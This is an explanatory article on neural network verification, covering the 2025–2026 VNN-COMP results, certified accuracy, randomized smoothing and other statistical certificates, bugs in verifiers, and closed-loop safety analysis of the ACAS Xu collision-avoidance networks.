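| Rules for collision-avoidance advice (ACAS Xu) | 1 |
| Stability or safety of a controlled system | 2 |
| Artificial or recycled problems for testing the verifiers | 3 |
| No description in the competition report | 3 |

Ten of the 22 benchmarks with a description are for local robustness. No description mentions invariance under a symmetry, such as swapping the two partners in the lender's network. Several image benchmarks require the original label throughout the region, but that label is known to be correct only at the centre.

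The benchmark closest to a collection of different properties comes from the aerospace company Collins. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from a series of sensor readings. Mechanics could use the estimate to replace parts when they need it and not on a fixed schedule. There are three convolutional networks, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and three kinds of property:

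- Robustness around a point from the test data, with 2 to 16 inputs changing by between 5% and 40%.
- Monotonicity around such a point, for shifts of between 5% and 20%.
- If-then rules, which require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in certain ranges.

As with the lender's score, a constant estimate satisfies the monotonicity properties, and also the robustness properties if they only limit how far the estimate moves. The if-then rules can exclude a constant estimate if two of them require ranges that don't overlap. These rules encode an engineer's knowledge of what the answer should be, but only to within a range.

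Six of the seven tools in 2025 settled all 62 Collins instances, proving 39 and finding counterexamples to the other 23, so more than a third of the properties were false for these networks. Kaulen and colleagues don't break these results down by kind of property. A false property need not mean a bad network, because if 16 sensor readings change by 40%, the component may really be in a different condition, as with Liu's relevant perturbations.

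### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 competition was larger, with thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks containing 3,618 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table covers the regular track, the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. That track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the two years' scores aren't comparable. The table lists all seven tools from 2025 and the newcomer Vibecheck.

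| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | Proofs | Counter-examples | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counter-examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
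| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |

Some entries under "proofs" are not strict proofs. SobolBox never gives one because it samples points, and one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

α,β-CROWN won both years. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, the α in the inequality above, to tighten the final bound. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, uses similar techniques. Its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months.

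Another entrant, SuperSimple, gives a rough idea of how much the splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen built it as a baseline that searches for a counterexample, tries linear relaxation, and then stops. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and gave some wrong answers. Still, it suggests that simple methods find most of the counterexamples that any entrant finds, while most proofs need more work.

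In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the regular track's 2,699 instances, or 95%. That percentage depends heavily on the choice of problems. The safeNLP benchmark, whose sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, supplied 1,080 of the instances. On the larger image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of 200. That benchmark's proposers had removed the images that a basic relaxation could verify, and for another image benchmark they also removed most of the images with counterexamples. So the percentages compare tools on selected problems and don't estimate how often a network is robust.

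The size of the network matters less than one might expect. The 2025 winner settled all 18 instances for VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. A small region leaves few neurons unstable. In the two-neuron network, no neuron is unstable below radius 0.25, and the output is 2*x*₂. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's benchmark Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same true property harder to prove.

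The 2026 competition also introduced a file format in which a property can refer to several networks or several runs of the same network, so users can specify monotonicity over a whole region directly. One new benchmark has 50 monotonicity instances on the ACAS Xu networks, but the competition report doesn't describe them yet.

### How much of the input space do proofs cover?

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each scaled to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose a verifier proves robustness with radius 0.1 around one of these images. Each pixel can then vary over a range of at most 0.2, so the proof covers at most

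$$0.2^{784}\approx 10^{-548}$$

of the cube of all possible pixel values. Proofs around all 60,000 training images would cover less than 10⁻⁵⁴³ of it.

Volume is a poor measure of coverage, so these numbers are less damning than they sound. Almost all of the cube consists of random noise that nobody will ask the network to classify, so a figure near 100% would be neither achievable nor useful. The covered fraction also depends mostly on the number of pixels. Doubling the radius to 0.2 raises it to only about 10⁻³¹², while storing the same digits at 56 × 56 pixels, at the original radius, lowers it to about 10⁻²¹⁹², although the task is the same. The measure would also give 100% to a constant classifier, which ignores its input.

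A better measure weights inputs by how often they occur. One such measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network gives the correct label and a verifier proves that the label stays the same within the radius. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to be provably robust. One correctly classifies 83.54% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its certified accuracy is 66.04% for a radius of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A network of the same design trained for a radius of 8/255 has an accuracy of 57.19% and a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

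If new photographs resemble the test images, the first network should classify every point in the surrounding cube correctly for about two thirds of them. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about one percentage point. The two-thirds figure is probably a little low, because the verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images, some of which may be robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the 1,000-second time limit. These networks are small by current standards, so the computation needed for proofs would limit the use of certified accuracy as a measure for much larger ones.

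Certified accuracy concerns the cube around each new image, not the cubes that the verifier has already checked. Two people's handwritten sevens will almost always differ by more than 0.1 at some pixel, because moving the edge of a stroke by one pixel can turn black into white, so a new seven will almost never fall inside the certified cube of an old one. To get a proof for the new image, an operator has to run the verifier again, and without a label that run can prove only that the network's prediction is stable across the cube, not that it is correct.

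Coverage is easier to interpret when the region is stated in physical units. In the MetaRoom benchmark, verifiers check whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves slightly, for example by up to 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees in either direction. The 2025 winner settled 99 of the 100 instances. Covering one degree of rotation in one scene would take 2,000 such intervals, and covering one metre of movement would take 50,000. That is a lot of proofs, but an engineer can plan with these numbers, unlike 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Because the camera moves along one line at a time, the number of intervals grows only in proportion to the distance.

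Sometimes it isn't clear which real inputs a region contains. For safeNLP, Marco Casadio and colleagues rephrase a sentence in many ways, convert each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box around the results. They then ask whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same answer. In 2025 the winner proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in 647. But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof may not cover rephrasings that nobody generated, because they may lie outside the box.

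A verifier can sometimes cover the whole input space when a network has few inputs. The benchmark cersyve, by Yujie Yang and colleagues, deals with controlled systems that have two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds. Its properties range over the whole bounded state space, whereas most other benchmarks, according to Yang and colleagues, cover small regions around data points or part of the space. Volume is a more sensible measure here because each point in the space stands for a state of the system. Of the 12 instances in 2025, six held and six failed. The properties that held are safety properties, which require that the certified states satisfy the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the certified set. A controller that kept the system at rest in a safe state could meet both requirements without performing its task.

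## How does a statistical certificate differ from a proof?

A statistical certificate uses random samples instead of a verifier's case analysis, which can grow very quickly. Its guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, and often concerns a slightly different claim from the one a verifier would prove.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier *f* and build a second classifier, *g*, from it. Imagine adding random noise to a photograph *x* many times and giving each noisy copy to *f*. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the class that *f* chooses most often:

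$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise η is Gaussian and independent for each pixel, with standard deviation σ. Suppose *f* picks class A with probability at least $p_A$, and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then *g* answers A at every input closer to *x* than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

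where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a fraction *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. The distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. If we know only $p_A$, we can set $p_B = 1-p_A$, and the formula becomes *R* = σΦ⁻¹($p_A$).

If σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ is at least 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A perturbation of length 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change a hundred pixels by about 25 steps each on the 255-step brightness scale.

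The proof finds the worst-case *f*. Suppose *f* answers "dog" on 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph, and someone shifts the photograph slightly. An opponent who wants *g* to answer "cat" at the shifted photograph can choose any *f* that labels at most 1% of the original noise cloud "cat". The opponent does best to use that 1% on points that are rare in the original cloud and common in the shifted one. The ratio of the shifted density to the original density rises steadily in the direction of the shift, so the best choice is to label everything beyond a flat boundary "cat".

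Since 99% of the original cloud lies on the near side, this boundary is 2.326σ = 1.16 from the photograph. If the photograph moves 1.0 towards the boundary, 63% of the shifted cloud is still "dog". At 1.16 the cloud is half "dog" and half "cat", and beyond that "cat" has the majority. Any other *f* that meets the 99% condition labels at least as much of the shifted cloud "dog". The same worst case shows that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

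### Estimating the probability

For a neural network nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Draw 100,000 new copies and count how many *f* assigns to that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound on the class's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

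Step 2 uses new copies because a class can come top in a small batch partly by luck, and reusing that batch would inflate the estimate. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "dog", the lower bound is about 0.990 and the radius is again 1.16.

The number of samples limits the radius even when every copy gets the same answer. After *n* unanimous samples, the lower bound on the probability of that answer is α^(1/*n*), where α is the allowed error probability, here 0.001. The table shows the resulting limits for σ = 0.5.

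| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on the probability | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

A constant classifier is robust at every radius, but no run of this procedure could certify that, because the number of samples limits the radius it can certify. Taking more samples raises this limit slowly. On ImageNet, one certificate with 100,000 samples took 110 seconds, so a million samples would take about 18 minutes and raise the limit by 0.27.

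### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier *g*, not to *f*. Suppose *f* outputs "cat" in small regions that fill 0.5% of the noise cloud, and one of these regions lies right beside the photograph. A verifier could then find a counterexample to the robustness of *f*, even though *g* still outputs "dog" out to a distance of at least 1.16. An engineer who relies on the certificate therefore has to deploy *g*.

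A statistical certificate covers one input at a time, and the prediction it certifies may be wrong. The random draw of noise produces a false certificate with probability at most 0.1%.

The operator cannot compute *g* exactly at prediction time either. A program takes a vote over perhaps 100 noisy copies of the image and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can move an image to a point within the certified radius where the vote is nearly even. The program may then abstain, although the certificate rules out a different class.

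Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because *f* has to recognise noisy images. At a radius of 0.5, the best ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images and certifiably right on 49%. At a radius of 3, which required more noise, the figures were 44% and 12%. These come from 500 test images, so each has a standard error of about two percentage points.

The radius of 0.5 can't be compared directly with the 2/255 used for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the two are measured in different norms. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 pixel values. If they all change by the same amount, an L2 radius of 0.5 allows each to change by only about a third of one brightness step. The advantage of smoothing was that it worked on networks large enough to classify such photographs. According to Cohen and colleagues, nobody had scaled exact verification beyond networks of about 100,000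 activations by 2019.

### Counting failures

Engineers can use random samples to put an upper bound on how often a network violates a property. If the violation rate is *p*, then *n* independent trials all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. So if 3,000 trials all pass, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion at the same confidence takes about three billion trials without a violation.

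A low violation rate is weaker than robustness. The two-neuron network in the previous section was robust around (1, 0.5) for radii below 0.5. At radius 0.501, the network fails on the thin strip where *x*₂ is negative, which is 0.1% of the square. A thousand random points have a 37% chance of all missing the strip. The engineer would then correctly conclude that the network fails on at most 0.3% of the square, but would be wrong to claim that it is robust there.

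Conformal prediction turns samples into a range for the next output. For the same square, an engineer could record the output *y* at 999 random points and take the tenth smallest value. The output at the next random point is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values, so with probability 99% it is at least the tenth value. Here the tenth value would be about 0.018, which is positive, so the method would typically support class A despite the strip. The 99% is an average over draws of the 999 points. For one particular draw, the true share of points with outputs at or above the tenth value typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points.

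The verifier NNV and its developers' new Python tool, n2v, both include a conformal probabilistic method. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the developers present NNV's method as a way to handle larger networks and inputs. The competition scores "holds" verdicts from such methods the same way as proofs. SobolBox based its 204 verdicts of this kind in 2026 on samples and an optimiser, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results against it, so sampling was a good guide on these benchmarks. However, if no other tool has proved a property, "correct" may only mean that nobody found a counterexample.

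### The distribution behind each guarantee

Probability can also be part of the property itself. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) requires a condition on a network's output distribution to hold for every input distribution in a given set. For example, if a photograph belongs to none of the network's classes, the network's average confidence in each class should be low under every noise distribution in the set. The method computes a guaranteed bound on the worst case, so the evidence is deductive although the property is probabilistic. For a network with random weights trained on handwritten digits, it raised the provable robust accuracy from 60.2% to 74.6%.

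| Method | Distribution it depends on | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Gaussian noise that the operator generates | a faulty noise generator |
| Counting failures | the distribution of the test inputs | later inputs that differ from them |
| Conformal prediction | the distribution of the calibration inputs | later inputs that differ from them |
| Berrada and colleagues | every distribution in a stated set | real noise outside the set |

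Smoothing is unusual because it uses random samples to support a claim about every input in a ball, including those an attacker chooses. The operator controls the noise, so the guarantee needs no assumption about where inputs come from. By contrast, a lender who tests a credit network on last year's applicants can bound its failure rate only for similar applicants. The bound may not hold after a recession, or for applicants who adjust their figures until the network approves them.

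### How proofs fail

A deductive certificate has no stated error probability, but its derivation can contain a mistake. Berrada and colleagues illustrate their method by bounding the average of e^(−*X*), where *X* follows a normal distribution truncated to the range 0 to 1. They obtain an upper bound of 0.37, but their derivation uses 1 as the average of *X*, which is its average before truncation. If truncation has its usual meaning, the true value is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, so the bound is too low. Their general theorem doesn't depend on this example.

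Rounding is a more common problem. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the network runs in finite precision. Consider one neuron:

$$h=\max(0,\ x+16{,}777{,}216),\qquad y=h-16{,}777{,}216.$$

In exact arithmetic, *y* equals *x* for any positive *x*, so *y* is at least 0.6 whenever *x* lies between 0.6 and 1. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next representable number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and *y* is 0 for every input in the range. The bound proved for the mathematical network therefore fails in the program. Real networks rarely have such extreme weights, and rounding usually matters only when the output is very close to the boundary. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a margin larger than the possible rounding error, such as *y* ≥ 0.01 instead of *y* > 0.

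Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input of a counterexample has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the constraints by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that the status of borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

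Verifiers also have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a "holds" verdict usually comes with nothing to check. Competition organisers have mostly relied on other tools to find a contradiction. In 2023 the team behind the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no participant could find a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

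They designed their benchmark to catch such errors. For half of the inputs, they pick a random point within the perturbation radius and a wrong class for it. They then train a network to give the wrong class at that point and the right class at the other points a standard attack tries. These two aims conflict, so they keep the wrong answer's margin small and train against perturbations from several recent rounds. They discard any planted counterexample that a stronger attack can find. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

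The resulting collection has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In the 2025 competition every SoundnessBench instance had a counterexample, so, as Kaulen and colleagues note, a "holds" verdict probably meant a bug. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties in 60 instances:

| Tool | "Holds" verdicts accepted | Counterexamples accepted | Penalties |
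|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

PyRAT and CORA missed most of the hidden counterexamples but incurred no penalty, because a tool that gives no verdict makes no false claim. A penalty can mean a false proof or an invalid counterexample, so NeuralSAT's eight penalties in the table may not all be false proofs. The same caution applies to the 1,135 incorrect results that the organisers counted across the regular track. Of these, 955 came from one new tool, Agate, whose developer attributes them to a late bug in the code that processed its counterexamples.

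The 2026 results also contain a case much like Marabou's. On a vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, and ACT's results may be right, but it was much weaker elsewhere. It proved 35 instances on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and only 1 of the 50 unsatisfiable logic problems. ACT did not enter SoundnessBench. It does include a safeguard that runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results lie within the computed bounds. This can expose a bug, but passing it is again only statistical evidence.

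A better remedy is for the verifier to write a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Researchers have built verifiers that do this, though Zhou and colleagues point out that each method works only with its own verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Comparing what remains unproved

Sampling error can make a smoothed classifier's certificate false, but the probability of this has a known bound. An engineer who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence should expect at most about ten false certificates. The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so it also applies to a network as it actually runs, rounding errors included, provided that the noise is close enough to Gaussian. The code that computes the certificate can have bugs too, but it is short, since it only adds noise, counts answers and evaluates one formula.

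A sound verifier, by contrast, proves the property for the original network, with no exceptions within the region. But the verifier may have bugs, and the program may not compute the same function as the mathematical network. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of such errors. The competition's penalties don't provide an estimate, because they mix false proofs with faulty counterexamples and come from problems chosen to be difficult. For an image near a decision boundary, or a "holds" verdict that no other tool can reproduce, a deductive certificate may deserve less trust than a statistical one with 99.9% confidence.

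## Did verified properties make the ACAS Xu networks safe?

The certificates described so far apply to a network by itself, but when a network controls a vehicle, each output changes the next input. ACAS Xu, the best-known benchmark for neural network verifiers, comes from such a system, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn away from a nearby aircraft, the intruder. Its designers modelled such encounters as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions whose consequences are partly random. They computed a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. The table of scores takes up more than 2 GB, too much for current avionics.

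Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to approximate the table, and concluded from simulations that the networks perform as well as the original. The version used as a benchmark takes up less than 3 MB. The system has seven inputs:

- the distance ρ between the two aircraft
- the direction θ in which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading
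- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the ownship's
- the speeds of the ownship and the intruder
- the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each takes the other five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

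### The ten properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an early verifier and tested it on these networks with ten properties.

| No. | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
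| 3 | Intruder close ahead, approaching | Advise a turn | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Advise a turn | 42 | all proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | unfinished |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated |
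| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | proved |
| 10 | Distant intruder | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved |

With distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, property 3 is

$$1500\le\rho\le1800,\ |\theta|\le0.06,\ \psi\ge3.10,\ v_{\text{own}}\ge980,\ v_{\text{int}}\ge960\ \Rightarrow\ \text{clear of conflict does not score lowest}.$$

Property 5 covers a slower encounter at closer range, and it names the advisory:

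$$250\le\rho\le400,\ 0.2\le\theta\le0.4,\ -\pi\le\psi\le-\pi+0.005,\ 100\le v_{\text{own}}\le400,\ 0\le v_{\text{int}}\le400\ \Rightarrow\ \text{strong right scores lowest}.$$

Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of a network's input space. Property 7 covers the whole input space of one network but rules out only two of the five advisories.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. So the intended function did not have to satisfy property 2. But the counterexample to property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the table there, as simulations had already suggested, and the team planned to retrain it.

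The ten properties are still in use. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark of 186 instances, which includes properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Each instance has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original proofs took anywhere from seconds to days.

### Searching backwards from a collision

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of the network. A closed-loop property concerns the network together with the aircraft it steers. The advisory changes the ownship's heading, which changes the network's inputs a second later, and this repeats until the aircraft have passed each other or collided.

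Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed-loop property that two aircraft starting more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart never come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Aviation calls this a near mid-air collision, shortened to "collision" below.

The analysis assumes perfect sensors, an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A real system would also have to cope with noise, slow pilots and intruders that turn, but it should at least be safe in these easier conditions.

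Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network, which leaves a finite number of cases. It then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. With positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, use the equations of motion to compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
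3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where they would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, this group of collisions is unreachable. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the search has found a complete path to a collision.
5. Replay any such path without rounding, to check that the original system collides too. If it doesn't, use finer rounding and try again.

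The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision under the original system. In one case the ownship was slow, and the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the turn came too late. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system ordered a turn that put it back in the way.

Bak and Tran point out that the usual safety measure can hide collisions that the system causes. It compares the number of collisions in simulation with and without the system, so a system that prevents many collisions can score well even if it causes a few new ones.

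The proof succeeded for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases, with finer rounding than in the first search. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and the original system had a collision at 964.1 feet per second.

The proof covers only the system with rounded inputs. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,200 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

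### What random simulation missed

To compare their method with testing, Bak and Tran also simulated 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in earlier evaluations of the system. They did this a hundred times for aircraft in level flight and a hundred times for aircraft losing vertical separation.

| | Level flight | Losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
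| Fastest ownship in a collision, random runs (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision, backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

Collisions are much rarer in the second setting because the aircraft have to meet horizontally just as they reach the same height. With an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, a single batch has about a 93% chance of containing none. Like the random points that missed the thin strip in the two-neuron example, such a batch would not show that the collision rate is zero, though it would put the rate below about two in a million.

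These rates also depend on the choice of encounters. Bak and Tran drew speeds and angles uniformly from the whole operating range, while earlier evaluations used models of how aircraft actually fly and included sensor errors. One earlier evaluation estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 10⁻⁴, but its simulations could not separate collisions caused by the system from those caused by bad measurements.

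### One decision and a whole flight

The roughly 1,700 level-flight collisions in the random runs violated none of the ten properties. In these collisions the ownship never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second and the intruder never flew slower than 927.6. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the ownship flies at 980 or more, and property 5 only when the intruder flies at 400 or less. Properties 7 to 10 concern networks that the system doesn't use in level flight. Katz and colleagues proved the remaining one, property 6.

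More properties of the same kind would cover more situations, but each would still concern a single decision. Under property 3, for example, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Whatever the network advises, the aircraft will come within 500 feet of each other, which only an earlier turn could have prevented.

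A network could also satisfy property 3 every second by alternating between left and right turns, which would take the ownship almost straight ahead. Safety depends on the combined effect of the advisories over the whole encounter, so proving it requires the equations of motion as well as the network. Katz and colleagues recognised this and suggested combining their verifier with an analysis of which states are safe from collision.

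*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) uses "safe" more loosely, to describe a network that satisfies every one of the ten properties that applies to it. Its method guarantees this for all 45 networks by building a correction into each one. The guarantee covers only single decisions and doesn't rule out collisions like those above.

One of the collisions Bak and Tran found suggests a useful open-loop property. A few seconds before the end of the 159-second encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as θ jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the collision. Both values of θ mean that the intruder is directly behind, so the network should give the same scores for both. None of the ten properties requires this invariance.

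Tools for open-loop and closed-loop properties are still largely separate. Kaulen and colleagues describe the verifiers' competition as open-loop, although one entrant, CORA, can also analyse closed loops. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to prove that a small drone eventually gets close to a given flight path and stays close for as long as it flies. The verifier Marabou could not handle the differential equations of flight, and CORA could not handle unlimited time, so they turned to two simpler problems instead.

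### Checking the networks against the table

Unlike image classifiers, the ACAS Xu networks have a reference answer, given by lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each previous advisory, each with 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 entries, or nearly 90 million. The tables determine a single advisory at each grid point. Between grid points, the advisory depends on a further rule, such as using the nearest grid point or interpolating the scores. Once engineers have chosen a rule, the tables fully specify what the networks should output.

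The 2021 paper *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding inputs to grid points before they reach the network. The network then receives only grid points, so engineers can check it by running it on every one.

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table calls for no turn, but on only 57% to 70% where it calls for a turn. An overall average would mostly reflect the first figure, because the no-turn advisory, "clear of conflict", covers a large part of the space. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between table versions, since the networks learned from an early one. A disagreement also isn't always dangerous, for example when a network advises a weak left turn and the table advises a strong one.

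Engineers can remove such errors by combining a network with a list of exceptions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run each network on every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the program rounds the inputs to the nearest grid point, checks the list for that point, and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The combination agrees with the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, though a less accurate network needs a longer list.

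They built this for simplified, open-source systems. For horizontal turns, 40 networks were correct on 99.65% of the points and, together with the exceptions, took up 4.76 MiB. For climbing and descending, the figures were 97.77% and 222.83 MiB. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and a version covering the full operating range would be much larger.

An earlier hybrid by Damour and colleagues (2021) gave a stronger guarantee on a smaller problem. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, not just at its corners. They added the boxes that failed to the list of exceptions. This worked for level flight with each aircraft at one fixed speed.

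Boniol and colleagues encode the advisories without a network, using binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that store identical branches only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table, compared with 944 MB for the original. They omit the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when there are several intruders, but for one intruder they weaken the main reason for using a network, which is to save memory.

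### Is the table itself safe?

A network that agrees with the table is only as safe as the table. Checking that agreement is closer to what simulation researchers call code verification than to validation. The table is the computed solution of a decision problem that balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts under assumptions about how aircraft move, so even an optimal table can allow some collisions.

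Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the tables and found violations of properties 1, 2, 5 and 7. They ask whether the ground truth should be the table or the operational requirements. Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 and 7 for only one previous advisory, and the violations occur only for others. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores that the diagrams don't store. Within their original scope, properties 3 to 10 all hold in the tables. Still, a violation outside that scope could be a mistake in either the table or the property, and someone has to decide which.

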